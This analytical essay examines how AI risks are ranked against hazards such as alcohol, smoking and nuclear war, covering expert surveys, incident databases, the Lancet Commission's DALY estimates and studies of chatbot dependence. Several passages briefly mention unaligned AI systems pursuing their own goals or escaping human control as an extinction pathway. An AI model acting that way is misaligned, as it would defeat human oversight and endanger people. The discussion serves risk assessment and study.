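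The financial threshold looked low to some of the experts. In several comments, experts used a threshold of $20 billion a year, which is $100 billion spread over five years, and one wrote that AI-assisted scams already exceed it. Another expert calculated that if a million software engineers each lost a year's pay of $100,000, the loss would count as a catastrophe under the rubric, even in a future that was good for society as a whole.

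Experts in the survey estimated how likely each level of harm was "to occur" from a risk over five years. The question did not specify whether to add up ordinary losses over the five years or to imagine a single disaster. Two experts who expected the same events could therefore have given very different answers.

Saeri and colleagues first set the financial threshold at $10 billion. Six experts who tested the survey found this too low because some risks already cause more damage than that every year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion but left the top of the "severe" level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits no level. They acknowledge this gap and warn that small changes to the rubric could move some risks across the 10% line. They also suspect that the levels don't match across kinds of harm, since permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100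 million deaths than to one million.

The study's practical conclusion depends on these thresholds. Saeri and colleagues argue that many safety frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as intolerable, and they cite American guidelines for dams, which are mainly about preventing deaths. The argument is strong if the experts had mass deaths in mind, but much weaker if they were thinking of financial losses spread across the world.

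Other forecasts don't settle how high the chances are, because each uses its own threshold. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments gave chances of only 0.01% to 0.35%, but for disasters that kill about 800 million people by 2030. They found closer agreement, within a factor of ten, with forecasting platforms. The platform question they cite is whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. That equates one death with $200 million, 2,000 times the rate implied by the Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe.

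### Overlapping risks and a second ranking

The ranking also depends on how the catalogue divides up AI risks. The two risks with the highest chances of catastrophe, "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", overlap. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that if an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the harm could count under both.

Some entries are causes of harm more than kinds of harm. Competition between developers causes harm by making other risks worse, and one expert thought the same was true of lack of transparency. A drug ranking would have the same problem if it listed weak licensing laws next to alcohol.

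The experts also chose up to three risks that concerned them most, this time from the full list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8% of experts, followed by power centralisation at 23.5%. If every expert had picked three at random, about 12.5% would have chosen each risk, so no risk was an overwhelming favourite.

Overreliance on AI, which includes emotional dependence on chatbots, ranked eighth by concern but 20th by severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have noticed some risks outside their own field more readily, or cared about effects that the rubric leaves out. The second explanation is plausible, because none of the rubric's ten kinds of harm covers psychological damage. But the raters also differed between the two rankings, since only people who claimed expertise in overreliance judged its severity.

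If specialists in some fields are more pessimistic than those in others, that difference could change the order of the whole severity ranking. Saeri and colleagues also warn that people who volunteer for such a survey may be unusually concerned.

### Ranking by order alone

Another approach is to rank harms that have already happened. In *AI Harmonics*, Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) wanted to do this without deciding how many dollars equal a death. They reasoned that people can often agree that one harm is worse than another without agreeing by how much.

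Vei and colleagues used 816 expert annotations of incidents from AIAAIC, a public collection of incidents and controversies involving AI. Each annotation recorded the kind of harm and which of nine groups it affected. They then ranked the groups by severity, from artists and content creators at the bottom, through workers and users, to government and the general public at the top. Severity therefore depends on who was harmed rather than how badly, so an injury to a worker ranks below an inconvenience to the general public.

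Each kind of harm gets a score from 0 to 1, with higher scores meaning higher priority. They define the score as the area under a curve, but it simplifies to

score = (average rank of the affected groups − ½) / 9

Political and economic harm scored highest at 0.85, which means the average affected group ranked about eighth out of nine. Physical and psychological harm followed at 0.73 each. Autonomy (0.53) and financial and business harm (0.51) scored lowest.

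Because the formula averages ranks, it treats each step between neighbouring groups as equally large, which is the assumption that Vei and colleagues wanted to avoid. The score also ignores the number of incidents, so five incidents that affected the general public would outrank 500 that affected users.

Vei and colleagues describe their order of the groups as illustrative, and they tested how much it affects the ranking of harms. They swapped neighbouring groups up to five times, and the ranking hardly changed. But reversing the order of nine groups takes 36 such swaps, so they tested only small disagreements about the order.

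Their other test shows how much the order of the groups can matter. Political and economic harm can score anything from 0.13 to 0.86 depending on that order, and the illustrative order gives it almost the highest possible score. If the order were reversed, it would come last with 0.15, and financial and business harm would come first with 0.49. The data alone therefore can't support the conclusion that political and economic harm needs "urgent attention".

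*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) later used severity ratings of 1,498 incidents instead of a ranking of affected groups. Environmental, infrastructure, property, physical and democracy-related harms ranked highest. The paper's indices measure how concentrated the ratings are, not how much harm there is. A kind of harm that is absent from almost every incident can appear highly concentrated, which may well explain why environmental harm ranked so high.

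### Incidents rated by a language model

The severity ratings of those 1,498 incidents came from the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*. A language model reads reports from the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from the public, and rates each incident from negligible to catastrophic on 13 kinds of harm. Ten match those in the Delphi rubric. The other three are psychological harm, child sexual exploitation and "epistemic harm" (harm to people's knowledge and beliefs). The tracker could therefore count emotional dependence on a chatbot as a harm.

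The ratings are hard to check because people disagree about them too. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot test in which two experts rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Several language models agreed with the ratings the experts settled on after discussion at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. The models are therefore a reasonable substitute for one human reader, but this level of agreement doesn't make the ratings precise.

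Narrower questions may produce better agreement. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) looked separately at injuries involving autonomous vehicles and reported average agreement of 0.56 between human raters and 0.69 between a language model and the humans. It used a slightly different statistic and few raters, so the comparison with 0.31 is only rough.

### What incident counts miss

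The incident record differs greatly from the Delphi panel's assessment. Of the 1,498 incidents, 567 involved malicious actors and only 24 fell under socioeconomic and environmental harm, according to Giudici and colleagues. Yet that category includes power centralisation, inequality and environmental harm, three of the five risks that the panel still put above 10% with mitigations. In an earlier version of the tracker, the MIT AI Risk Repository found only one incident with more than negligible direct environmental damage.

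These results are compatible. The tracker rates single events, so it misses harm that builds up gradually, such as job losses or the electricity use of data centres. It also can't include disasters that haven't happened yet. The panel could consider both but had to rely on judgment.

The record also depends on what people notice and report. About half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voice or images, according to the MIT AI Risk Repository. These systems may cause about half of the harm, but they may also be overrepresented because a fake video of a politician is easy to notice and makes a good news story. A biased hiring program can reject thousands of applicants who never learn why, so its harm may go unreported.

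There is no settled unit for counting AI incidents. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) raises the questions of whether near misses should count and whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. The AI Incident Database counts a continuous episode as one incident, so a Dutch system that wrongly flagged thousands of families for benefit fraud could count once, the same as a single fake video.

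Different databases may describe the same event in different words, which makes duplicates hard to spot when the databases are combined. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) pools three databases and keeps doubtful matches separate, because merging two different incidents by mistake would erase one of them. Some events may therefore appear twice among its 1,901 incidents.

*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* treats trends in incident data as lower bounds on the harm. That is sensible, but lower bounds can't be used to rank harms unless reporters miss a similar share of each. If the record contains 200 cases of fraud and 20 of discrimination, discrimination could still be more common. Incident counts also can't be used to calculate harm per use, because nobody knows how often people used the systems without trouble.

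### Why none of these rankings places AI beside other hazards

All three rankings contain only AI risks. An AI Harmonics score has meaning only within its own list of affected groups. The tracker's counts could be compared with those for another hazard only if people reported that hazard's harms in the same way, and news outlets do not report every case of cirrhosis, for example.

The Delphi study comes closest to placing AI among other risks, because it measures severity in deaths and dollars, which also apply to other hazards. But its panel did not rate any other hazards, and its scale would barely distinguish the largest ones. Road traffic kills more than a million people worldwide every year, so it would be almost certain to reach "catastrophic" over five years and would have a mean severity close to 5. A disaster certain to kill a billion people would also score 5.

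One expert on the panel also asked whether to count all the harm in which AI plays a part, or only the harm beyond what would have happened without it. The expert's example was a statistical formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, so that fewer of them receive transplants. If the alternative is an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance might not cover, the added harm may be smaller than the total number of deaths resulting from the formula. The survey left this choice to the experts, so their ratings may mix total harm with added harm.

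## Comparing malicious AI with smoking, alcohol and war in years of healthy life

In October 2026 the Lancet Commission on 21st Century Global Threats to Health, a group of experts brought together by a British medical journal, compared malicious AI with 16 other threats, including smoking, alcohol, obesity, war and pandemics. It expressed each threat as lost years of healthy life.

### How to calculate a DALY

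The disability-adjusted life year (DALY) has two parts, early death and illness:

DALYs = years of life lost + (years lived with illness × disability weight)

The disability weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death. Suppose a smoker develops lung disease at 50 and dies of it at 60. If the disease has a weight of 0.2, the ten years of illness count as 2 DALYs. If a healthy person of 60 could expect to live 30 more years, the early death adds another 30, for a total of 32 DALYs.

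An accident that made 160 people ill for one year, with the same weight of 0.2, would also amount to 32 DALYs. Anyone who ranks hazards by DALYs is making a moral judgment that this accident is as bad as one early death.

The weights come mostly from surveys in which people judge which of two patients is healthier. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation (IHME), the American research centre that led the Commission's work, gives blindness a weight of about 0.19. Slightly more than five years of blindness therefore count as much as one lost year of life, an equivalence many blind people might dispute.

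Counting the years lost to an early death also requires a standard life expectancy. IHME uses one standard for the whole world, so the death of a 30-year-old counts the same in Chad as in Japan. But the death of a 20-year-old adds roughly six times as many DALYs as the death of an 80-year-old.

Another choice is how much weight to give future years. Early versions of the DALY discounted them by 3% a year, though IHME later dropped this. With that discount, a healthy year lost in 2100 would count for about a ninth as much as one lost in 2025. This would raise smoking, which is killing people now, in a ranking of harms relative to an AI disaster that might happen in 50 years.

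### The Commission and its list

The Commission took almost four years. When IHME (2022) announced it, its list of threats included pandemics, climate change, conflict, obesity and antimicrobial resistance, but not AI. Before the report came out, CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, the summary of a podcast episode from a Washington think tank, described malicious AI as a "wildcard" that the Commission had to take into account. Murray, who directs IHME, and Natalia Kanem, a former head of the United Nations Population Fund, chaired the Commission and presented the report in Berlin on 11 October 2026.

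In *Is The World Ending?*, Anderson (2026) writes that Kanem called their definition of a threat "deliberately inclusive". The definition covers the largest causes of future health loss that policy can still change, so poor education appears on the same list as nuclear war.

Most of the main figures appear in Dockrill (2026), *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*. The figure for climate change comes from Cribb (2026), *Human extinction ‘now possible’ doctors warn*. The figures for malicious AI and nuclear conflict come from 凤凰网's *《柳叶刀》警告 ：AI比核武器更可能毁灭人类* (2026), a commentary that a user uploaded to a Chinese news portal.

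| Item | DALYs, 2025–2100 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| All disease and injury, baseline forecast | 246 billion | Dockrill |
| Obesity, with poor diet and inactivity | 23.1 billion | Dockrill |
| Malicious AI | About 10.4 billion | 凤凰网 |
| Nuclear conflict | About 9.35 billion | 凤凰网 |
| Climate change | About 1.89 billion | Cribb |
| Smoking | More than 1 billion | Dockrill |
| High alcohol use | More than 1 billion | Dockrill |

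The two figures from 凤凰网 may be unreliable. The commentary describes the harm from AI as about as large as the harm from obesity, though the figure for obesity is more than twice as high. It also names biological weapons as the only way AI could cause extinction, whereas Cribb quotes a passage about AI systems escaping human control from the Commission's report.

The baseline of 246 billion DALYs comes to about 3.2 billion a year, or roughly four months of healthy life per person per year in a world of nine billion people. The Commission compares its figures with COVID-19, which caused about 500 million DALYs. Obesity's 23.1 billion is about 46 times that.

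Dockrill's only figure for smoking and alcohol is the 1 billion that every threat in their group exceeds. The top three threats in that group are obesity, low educational attainment and income inequality, in that order, so smoking and alcohol must rank lower. Either could still be above or below the 10.4 billion for malicious AI.

Smoking now accounts for about 6% of the healthy life lost worldwide. If that share stayed the same until 2100, smoking would cause a total of roughly 14 billion DALYs, more than the reported figure for AI. But that total includes harm that can no longer be avoided because people have already smoked for decades, whereas the Commission's figures measure only avoidable harm.

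### What counts as avoidable harm

World Health Summit's *Launch of the Findings from the Lancet Commission* explains that the Commission scores each threat by the difference in DALYs between a plausible best future and a plausible worst one. The score therefore differs from both the harm a threat does now and the harm it will probably do.

This invented example shows how the choice can change a ranking. All figures are in billions of DALYs.

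| Hazard | Best future | Most likely future | Worst future | Avoidable harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 9 | 10 | 11 | 2 |
| Y | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 |

Y ranks above X, although X will probably do more than three times as much harm. This ranking makes sense for a government deciding where to act, because nothing it does will prevent the first 9 billion DALYs from X. But half of Y's score is harm that will happen only if things go worse than expected. Compared with the most likely future, better policy can prevent at most 2 billion DALYs from Y.

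The score also depends on how far apart the modellers set the two futures. If they raised Y's worst plausible future from 5 billion to 8 billion, its avoidable harm would rise from 4 billion to 7 billion, even if their best guess stayed at 3 billion.

Part of obesity's 23.1 billion also lies above the baseline, in a future where diets and weight get worse than the Commission expects, so the figure is not 9% of the baseline total. The category covers high body mass, poor diet and low physical activity, and the last two harm thin people as well. If these were three separate entries, each would have a smaller score, and obesity might lose first place.

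Accounts of the Commission's threshold differ. Dockrill says each of the 15 threats in the main group has more than 1 billion *avoidable* DALYs. At the launch, Kanem spoke of 1 billion cumulative DALYs "in the reference scenario", meaning the most likely future. A threat could meet one criterion but not the other. If the threshold were 2.5 billion, for example, X would qualify by its most likely harm but not by its avoidable harm.

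The scores can't be added together, because the Commission calculated each one separately and the same illness can count under several threats. If an obese man with high blood pressure has a stroke, it could count under both conditions.

### Where the AI figure comes from

Researchers can estimate the future harm from obesity by extending decades of data on weight, diet and disease. No such data exist for an AI disaster that kills most of humanity, so the Commission relied on forecasts. It used two probabilities of extinction from AI, 0.4% from superforecasters and 3% from AI specialists, which Anderson traces to the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament.

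Neither 凤凰网 nor Cribb explains how the Commission turned such probabilities into DALYs, but a rough calculation shows what the reported 10.4 billion implies. According to Cribb, the Commission expects the world's population to peak at 9.5 billion in 2064. If extinction killed 9 billion people and each lost 45 years of healthy life, the loss would be 405 billion DALYs, well above the baseline total for all disease and injury in the rest of the century. The expected loss is this figure multiplied by the chance of extinction.

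| Probability used | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths | Expected DALYs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.38% | 34 million | 1.5 billion |
| Implied by the reported figure | 2.6% | 231 million | 10.4 billion |
| AI specialists | 3% | 270 million | 12.2 billion |

On these assumptions, the reported figure is much closer to the specialists' view than to the superforecasters'. The extinction probability behind it may be lower than 2.6%, since AI disasters that kill many people without causing extinction would also add to the DALYs.

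The difference between 3% and 0.38% is also 2.6 percentage points, so the Commission may have used the superforecasters' estimate for its best future and the specialists' for its worst. The match could easily be a coincidence, because it depends on assuming 45 lost years. For nuclear war, the same method would give about 43 million expected deaths, while 凤凰网 reports 133 million. Deaths from nuclear wars that don't cause extinction could account for the difference.

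Cribb reports that AI experts and other forecasters together put the risk of extinction at 10%. This conflicts with Anderson's figures, which are more plausible because they match the tournament's published results. A 10% risk would also give an expected loss of about 40 billion DALYs, four times the reported figure.

The reported nuclear figures are also a little puzzling. Dividing 9.35 billion DALYs by 133 million deaths gives 70 DALYs per death, but most people alive today would lose fewer years than that if they died. The Commission may have expected famine to kill mainly children, or the total may include a lot of illness and injury among survivors.

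The figure of 133 million deaths from nuclear war is probably an average over many possible futures rather than a likely death toll, since Cribb reports that the Commission's range runs from no deaths to extinction. For example, a 4% chance of a war that kills 3.3 billion people would give that average. For conventional war, the Commission forecasts 81 million deaths by 2100, mostly in Africa, and it expects the actual toll to be roughly that large.

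Obesity's 23.1 billion is the difference between two futures, and Dockrill mentions no probability for either. The figure for AI, by contrast, makes sense only if someone multiplied an enormous loss by a small probability. If the Commission had treated AI like obesity and subtracted the best future from the worst, with extinction as the worst, AI would have scored about 400 billion. If it had instead multiplied obesity's worst future by a probability, obesity would have scored less than 23.1 billion.

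The different treatment is reasonable because extinction is hardly a "plausible" worst future in the ordinary sense, and using it without a probability would put AI first however unlikely extinction was. But the two scores then measure different things, so they are weak evidence that obesity is about twice as important as AI.

### If the probability is ten times lower or higher

If the disaster stays the same, changing its probability changes the AI figure in proportion.

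| Probability | DALYs from malicious AI | Comparison with the other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times lower | 1.04 billion | Just above the 1 billion minimum, and below climate change |
| As reported | 10.4 billion | Slightly above nuclear conflict, and less than half of obesity |
| Ten times higher | 104 billion | More than four times obesity |

A factor of ten in either direction is about as wide as the real disagreement. The specialists' estimate is eight times the superforecasters', and some people in the AI industry give far higher estimates than either group. Anderson notes that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%, over three times what the tournament's specialists gave for the rest of the century. Elon Musk has put the chance of "annihilation" at 20%. The bottom row of the table corresponds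 to a chance of 26%, ten times the 2.6% from the rough calculation.

AI would overtake obesity if its probability were a little more than twice as high, and would fall below 1 billion DALYs if its probability were divided by eleven. Its place among the 17 threats, when ranked by DALYs, therefore depends almost entirely on whose forecast the Commission used. Writing 10.4 billion instead of "somewhere between 1 and 100 billion" is false precision. Cribb reports that the Commission called its own conclusion about the probability of AI and nuclear disasters "tenuous".

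The forecasts also predate ChatGPT, and both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve. An estimate from late 2026 would have been a better basis for a report published then.

### Why AI shares the top of the pyramid

The Commission presents its results as a pyramid with three levels. The top level is for threats that could cause human extinction by 2100, and contains only malicious AI and nuclear conflict. The middle level contains the 15 "major catastrophic threats", including obesity, smoking, alcohol and conventional war. The bottom level contains other diseases and risks.

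AI ranks above obesity because the top level depends on the worst possible outcome, not the number of DALYs. Obesity cannot kill everyone, so it could not reach the top level even if its score were ten times as high.

Many people would agree that extinction is worse than the same number of deaths spread over generations, because nobody would be left to recover. The pyramid puts this view ahead of any difference in DALYs. Someone who thinks each lost year matters equally, whatever happens to the species, would put AI below obesity. Both rankings are consistent with the Commission's figures.

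The test has to consider probability as well as the worst possible outcome. Asteroids and supervolcanoes could also cause extinction, but the Commission left them out because they are so unlikely to do so this century. Assuming the same 9 billion deaths and 45 years lost per death, an asteroid with a one in a million chance of causing extinction would have an expected loss of about 400,000 DALYs, less than a thousandth of the 1 billion minimum. A threat would need about a 1 in 400 chance of causing extinction to reach that minimum through extinction alone.

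Cribb writes that the Commission also regards climate change as an extinction risk, but only after 2100. The study stops there, so climate change is in the middle level. A study that ran to 2200 might have three threats in the top level.

The Commission also left out mirror life, in this case because it considered it too early to estimate the danger. Mirror life means organisms built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in ordinary living things. Nobody has made such an organism, but some scientists fear that immune systems would fail to recognise one. Its omission therefore does not show whether it is more or less dangerous than AI. No AI system able to take over from humanity existed when the forecasters judged that risk either, but they had given a numerical estimate of it.

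Engineered pathogens are harder to place. The tournament's specialists thought they were more likely than nuclear war to cause extinction. The pyramid's middle level has an entry for naturally occurring pandemics, and biological weapons made with AI fall under malicious AI, but a virus engineered without AI has no obvious place on the list.

### Which AI harms the figure omits

The label "malicious AI" is too narrow for the pathways that Cribb lists from the report. In some, people use AI to design deadly germs, bring down governments or destroy financial systems. Another is "agentic, unaligned artificial general intelligence", a very capable AI system that pursues its own goals and could harm people without any human or machine intending harm. Participants in the tournament estimated the probability of extinction caused by AI, whether or not anyone used it maliciously, so their estimates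 fit the Commission's list of pathways better than they fit the label.

The figure leaves out most of the damage that AI does now. A DALY measures health, so money lost to deepfake fraud counts only if the victim becomes ill or dies. The same is true of unfair hiring decisions, lost privacy and lost jobs. Power centralisation, one of the leading risks in the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues, could do enormous damage without adding any DALYs.

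Some ordinary uses of AI affect health. A chatbot might worsen a user's depression, or a faulty medical system might recommend the wrong treatment. Cribb's list includes AI errors spreading through medicine, but by the rough calculation, extinction alone could account for all 10.4 billion. Any everyday harm in the total is probably too small to notice. If AI worsens depression, the harm may also appear under poor mental health, a separate threat on the list.

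Smoking and alcohol have less of this problem, since so much of their harm is disease. But the drug panels gave alcohol many of its points for crime, economic cost and damage to families, much of which DALYs would leave out. Relative to hazards that do nearly all their damage through disease, such as smoking, alcohol should therefore look less harmful in DALYs than in the panels' scores.

A count of DALYs also leaves out everyone who would have been born after an extinction, because people who never exist lose no healthy years. This affects the Commission's ranking of education. Dockrill explains that better education is expected to reduce the burden of disease partly by slowing population growth, because fewer people have fewer illnesses. By the same reasoning, extinction would have the benefit of ending all disease. An extinction in 2060 would prevent about 130 billion DALYs of ordinary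 illness and early death by 2100, about a third of the 405 billion it would cause. Few people would subtract the prevented DALYs from the harm, which suggests that DALYs are a poor unit for comparing extinction with disease.

### Is AI a greater danger than nuclear weapons?

According to the title of 凤凰网's commentary, *The Lancet* warns that AI is more likely than nuclear weapons to destroy humanity. The text adds that AI would do far more damage than a nuclear conflict.

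The tournament's forecasts support the title. Both the superforecasters and the specialists rated AI about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The superforecasters' ratio is better evidence because the same people judged both hazards.

The DALY figures do not support the second claim. The 10.4 billion for AI is only 11% more than the 9.35 billion for nuclear conflict. If the probability behind the AI figure were 2.3% instead of 2.6%, nuclear conflict would rank higher. Nobody can estimate the chance of an unprecedented disaster that precisely, so the figures show no meaningful difference between the two.

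However, the two groups disagreed about which was more likely to kill a tenth of humanity. Anyone writing a headline that AI is "more dangerous" would therefore need to specify whether they meant extinction, large disasters or average losses, and whose forecasts they used.

The evidence about nuclear danger is also much more direct. Nuclear weapons exist in large numbers, and Cribb quotes the Commission's count of 22 nuclear weapon accidents and 21 close calls between 1948 and 2010. These records show that some of the steps towards a war that causes worldwide famine have already happened, though they don't give the probability of such a war.

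### Reactions to the report

Early news coverage concentrated on extinction. Euronews' *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100* (2026) also has a shorter headline for sharing online, which mentions AI but not nuclear war. According to Век's *Ожирение, ИИ и ядерный конфликт* (2026), however, *The Lancet*'s editors wrote that the Commission's most important achievement might be to move global health beyond looking at harms one at a time.

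The most relevant criticism came a month before the report, in a public argument about Hubinger's estimate. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist of the AI Now Institute, an American research group that often criticizes the industry, objected that such probabilities cannot be verified or proved wrong and are therefore unscientific. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, put the chance of AI destroying the world by 2030 at 0% and called Hubinger's figure irresponsible.

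Nobody can verify Huang's 0% either. Khlaaf's point is more serious, and it applies to the Commission's use of the tournament as much as to one researcher's guess. Leaving AI out wouldn't have avoided the problem, because a government that spends nothing on a threat is acting as if its probability were close to zero. The Commission could have published a range for AI, or left it in the top level of the pyramid without converting it into DALYs.

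According to 凤凰网, the Commission stressed that it designed its measure to show where action could make a difference, not to dramatise the worst outcome. This is a fair defence of the scores for obesity and smoking, where researchers know which policies work and roughly how much illness they prevent. The score for AI rests on the assumption that policy could remove most of the danger, but nobody has shown which policy would do that.

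The Commission also proposes a permanent monitor to track the threats and update the estimates. Each update would probably change the score for obesity modestly, but switching between the superforecasters' 2022 estimate and the specialists' could change the score for AI eightfold.

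## What happens when AI uses are added to a list of familiar hazards

The Lancet Commission included malicious AI as a single entry in a list that also covered obesity and smoking. Most everyday uses of AI do not appear on any such list. Adding one raises several problems before anyone scores it, though most of these also arise with familiar hazards.

### Technology, product or use

The score depends on whether the panel takes "AI" to mean a technology, such as language models, a product, such as Character.AI (an app for talking to invented characters), or a use, such as talking to a chatbot for company. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, Nagata, Hur and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on young people and found that poor mental health is associated mainly with using AI to meet social or emotional needs. Using it to learn or look things up is generally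 unrelated to such problems, or even associated with better mental health.

One score for all chatbots would average these uses. Suppose 95 of every 100 users only want help with their work and score 2 for dependence, while the other five want company and score 80. The average is about 6, which describes neither group.

People confide in general-purpose assistants as well as companion apps, as Suh, Hadley and Saha (2026) point out in *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use*, so a list of companion apps would miss many of these users. Some therapy tools are also chatbots, but Nagata and colleagues note that they usually work under clinical oversight, unlike consumer products. It is therefore most workable to score a use rather than a product, and "companion chatbots" here means talking to any consumer chatbot for company or emotional support.

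Alcohol has a milder form of this problem. The word covers both a glass of wine with dinner and a bottle of vodka a day, but the drug is the same in both. Electricity is a closer parallel to AI as a whole. It starts fires and electrocutes people, but ranking it against smoking would not be useful, because people use electricity for almost everything.

On a list ranked by total harm, AI would also rank higher as a single entry than any of its uses would if it were split into twenty entries. Obesity likewise scored higher because the Lancet Commission combined it with poor diet and inactivity.

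### Harm that counts twice

AI often does damage by making an existing hazard worse. In an invented example, burglary costs a country £8 billion a year and fraud costs it £10 billion, of which £3 billion would not have been lost without AI.

| Where AI-assisted fraud counts | Fraud | Burglary | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under fraud only | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Under AI only | 7 | 8 | 3 |
| Under both | 10 | 8 | 3 |

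Fraud ranks above burglary in the first row and below it in the second, although the victims' losses are the same in both. The third row adds up to £21 billion, which is £3 billion more than the victims lost.

Counting the harm under both hazards is still legitimate if each figure means "the harm that would disappear if this hazard did" and nobody adds the figures up. Suppose a depressed teenager dies, and removing either the depression or the chatbot would have prevented the death. The death then belongs under both. Such overlap may be common, since Nagata and colleagues think problematic AI use both grows out of existing vulnerabilities and worsens them.

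Familiar hazards overlap in the same way. A death caused by a drunk driver can count under both alcohol and road traffic. But police can test a driver's blood, and researchers have spent decades estimating what share of crashes alcohol causes. Nobody has a comparable estimate of how much fraud would disappear without AI.

### Exposure, change and missing history

To calculate harm per use, an analyst needs to know how much use there is. For alcohol, sales figures give the litres drunk and surveys give the number of drinkers. For companion chatbots, the analyst could count users, hours, messages or emotional conversations, but most of these figures are private or uncertain. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* (Diel, Torous and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which between 24% and 48.7% of users turned to chatbots for their mental health. Choosing one figure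 over the other could double or halve an estimate of harm per user.

Counting a product's users is easier but less informative. A group of American state attorneys general told a court in October 2026 that Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly users, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The figure doesn't show how many of them were lonely teenagers who talked to it every night. Counting gamblers has the same problem, because some buy a weekly lottery ticket and others lose a month's wages, but the money people lose is a natural measure of exposure.

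AI products also change faster than researchers can study them. Participants in the study by Suh and colleagues used the chatbots of summer 2024, but the results came out in November 2026. In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT to make harmful conversations less likely to escalate, although Diel and colleagues report that early independent tests still found risks. A product may also disappear before a panel can meet. CBS News reports in *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* that Character.AI's maker filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, after several families sued it.

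Street drugs and e-cigarettes change quickly too. Fentanyl, for example, transformed the American drug market within a few years. Alcohol hardly changes, so a panel's score for it can stay useful for a decade.

Finally, some AI harms, such as an AI-enabled pandemic, have never happened, so they have no past frequency. The same is true of a war between two nuclear powers. For alcohol, gambling or road traffic, by contrast, a panel can start from last year's figures.

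### An invented scoring of three hazards

A small example shows how much these uncertainties matter. All its numbers are invented, including the weights in the column headings. The scores measure total harm in one country, and the worst of the three hazards on each criterion scores 100.

| Hazard | Mortality (0.4) | Dependence (0.3) | Harm to others (0.3) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 100 | 80 | 100 | 94 |
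| Online gambling | 20 | 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Companion chatbots | 2–30 | 20–90 | 5–50 | 8–54 |

The lowest total for chatbots is 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 5, or about 8. The highest is 0.4 × 30 + 0.3 × 90 + 0.3 × 50, or 54.

Alcohol ranks above chatbots wherever the chatbots' true scores lie within their ranges, because even their highest possible total is 40 points below alcohol's. With different weights, chatbots could match alcohol only if dependence, the one criterion on which they can score higher, received more than 83% of the weight.

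Chatbots could rank above gambling, because their range extends above gambling's 50. Gambling is more likely to rank second, however, because chatbots pass 50 only if all three of their scores are fairly close to the top of their ranges. If every value in each range is equally likely, chatbots have about a 0.3% chance of passing 50 when the three scores vary independently, and about a 9% chance when they rise and fall together.

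But gambling's scores would be uncertain too. If its mortality score could be anything from 10 to 30 and its score for harm to others anything from 20 to 60, its total would range from 40 to 60. The ranges for the two totals would then overlap between 40 and 54, so a panel that published a firm order would be guessing.

### Evidence on dependence

Dependence accounts for 21 of the 46 points between the lowest and highest totals for chatbots, so better evidence on it would narrow the range most. It is also the most studied of the three criteria. Diel and colleagues found 119 papers on the mental health harms of chatbots, 36 of which dealt with dependence.

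Most of this research is weak. More than half of the 36 papers report only correlations, and many use questionnaires adapted from research on smartphone or internet addiction. Diel and colleagues note that nobody has checked these questionnaires against clinical assessments. One survey of 1,000 users found light to moderate dependence in 76%. A share that high suggests the questionnaire also counted ordinary enthusiasm as dependence.

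Suh and colleagues followed people for longer than most researchers have. In 2024 another team asked some volunteers to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes a day for five weeks, for purposes such as managing stress, while others carried on as usual. Neither group reported becoming more dependent. A year later Suh and colleagues surveyed 114 of the 149 volunteers. Those who were more strongly motivated to use AI in 2024, whether for escape, company, entertainment or practical help, showed more problematic use in 2025. Emotional use explained more of this link than frequency of use did.

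This is a good reason not to measure exposure in hours alone. But the researchers measured problematic use only in 2025, so they can't show that it had grown. The questionnaire they adapted also counts using a chatbot to relieve helplessness or anxiety as a sign of problematic use, so part of the link between problematic use and emotional purposes probably comes from the questionnaire itself.

Randomised trials give better evidence of cause and effect. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), one group talked to a companion chatbot every day for three weeks while another played word games. The groups did not differ significantly in loneliness or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reports that the trial had 183 participants and that, four weeks after it ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming than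 the chatbot.

That result makes a dependence score near 90 harder to defend for the average person. It is weaker evidence about people who seek out a companion because they are lonely, and three weeks is a short time for a dependence to develop. A larger trial, described in *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?*, gave 981 people different versions of ChatGPT for 28 days. Because everyone was given a chatbot, the trial can show which version is worse but not whether people would be better off without one.

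Dependence on AI may be more a result of distress than a cause of it. Nagata and colleagues describe a study of Chinese adolescents in which anxiety and depression predicted later dependence, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. If so, a panel would have to decide whether dependence that does no further damage is a harm.

Harm scores also leave out benefits, which makes a ranking harder to interpret. In *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults*, a survey in Guangzhou, China, people who used AI for company were less lonely than others, but among those users, the more dependent ones were lonelier. The survey covered a single point in time, so it can't show whether the chatbots caused either difference.

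### Evidence on deaths and harm to others

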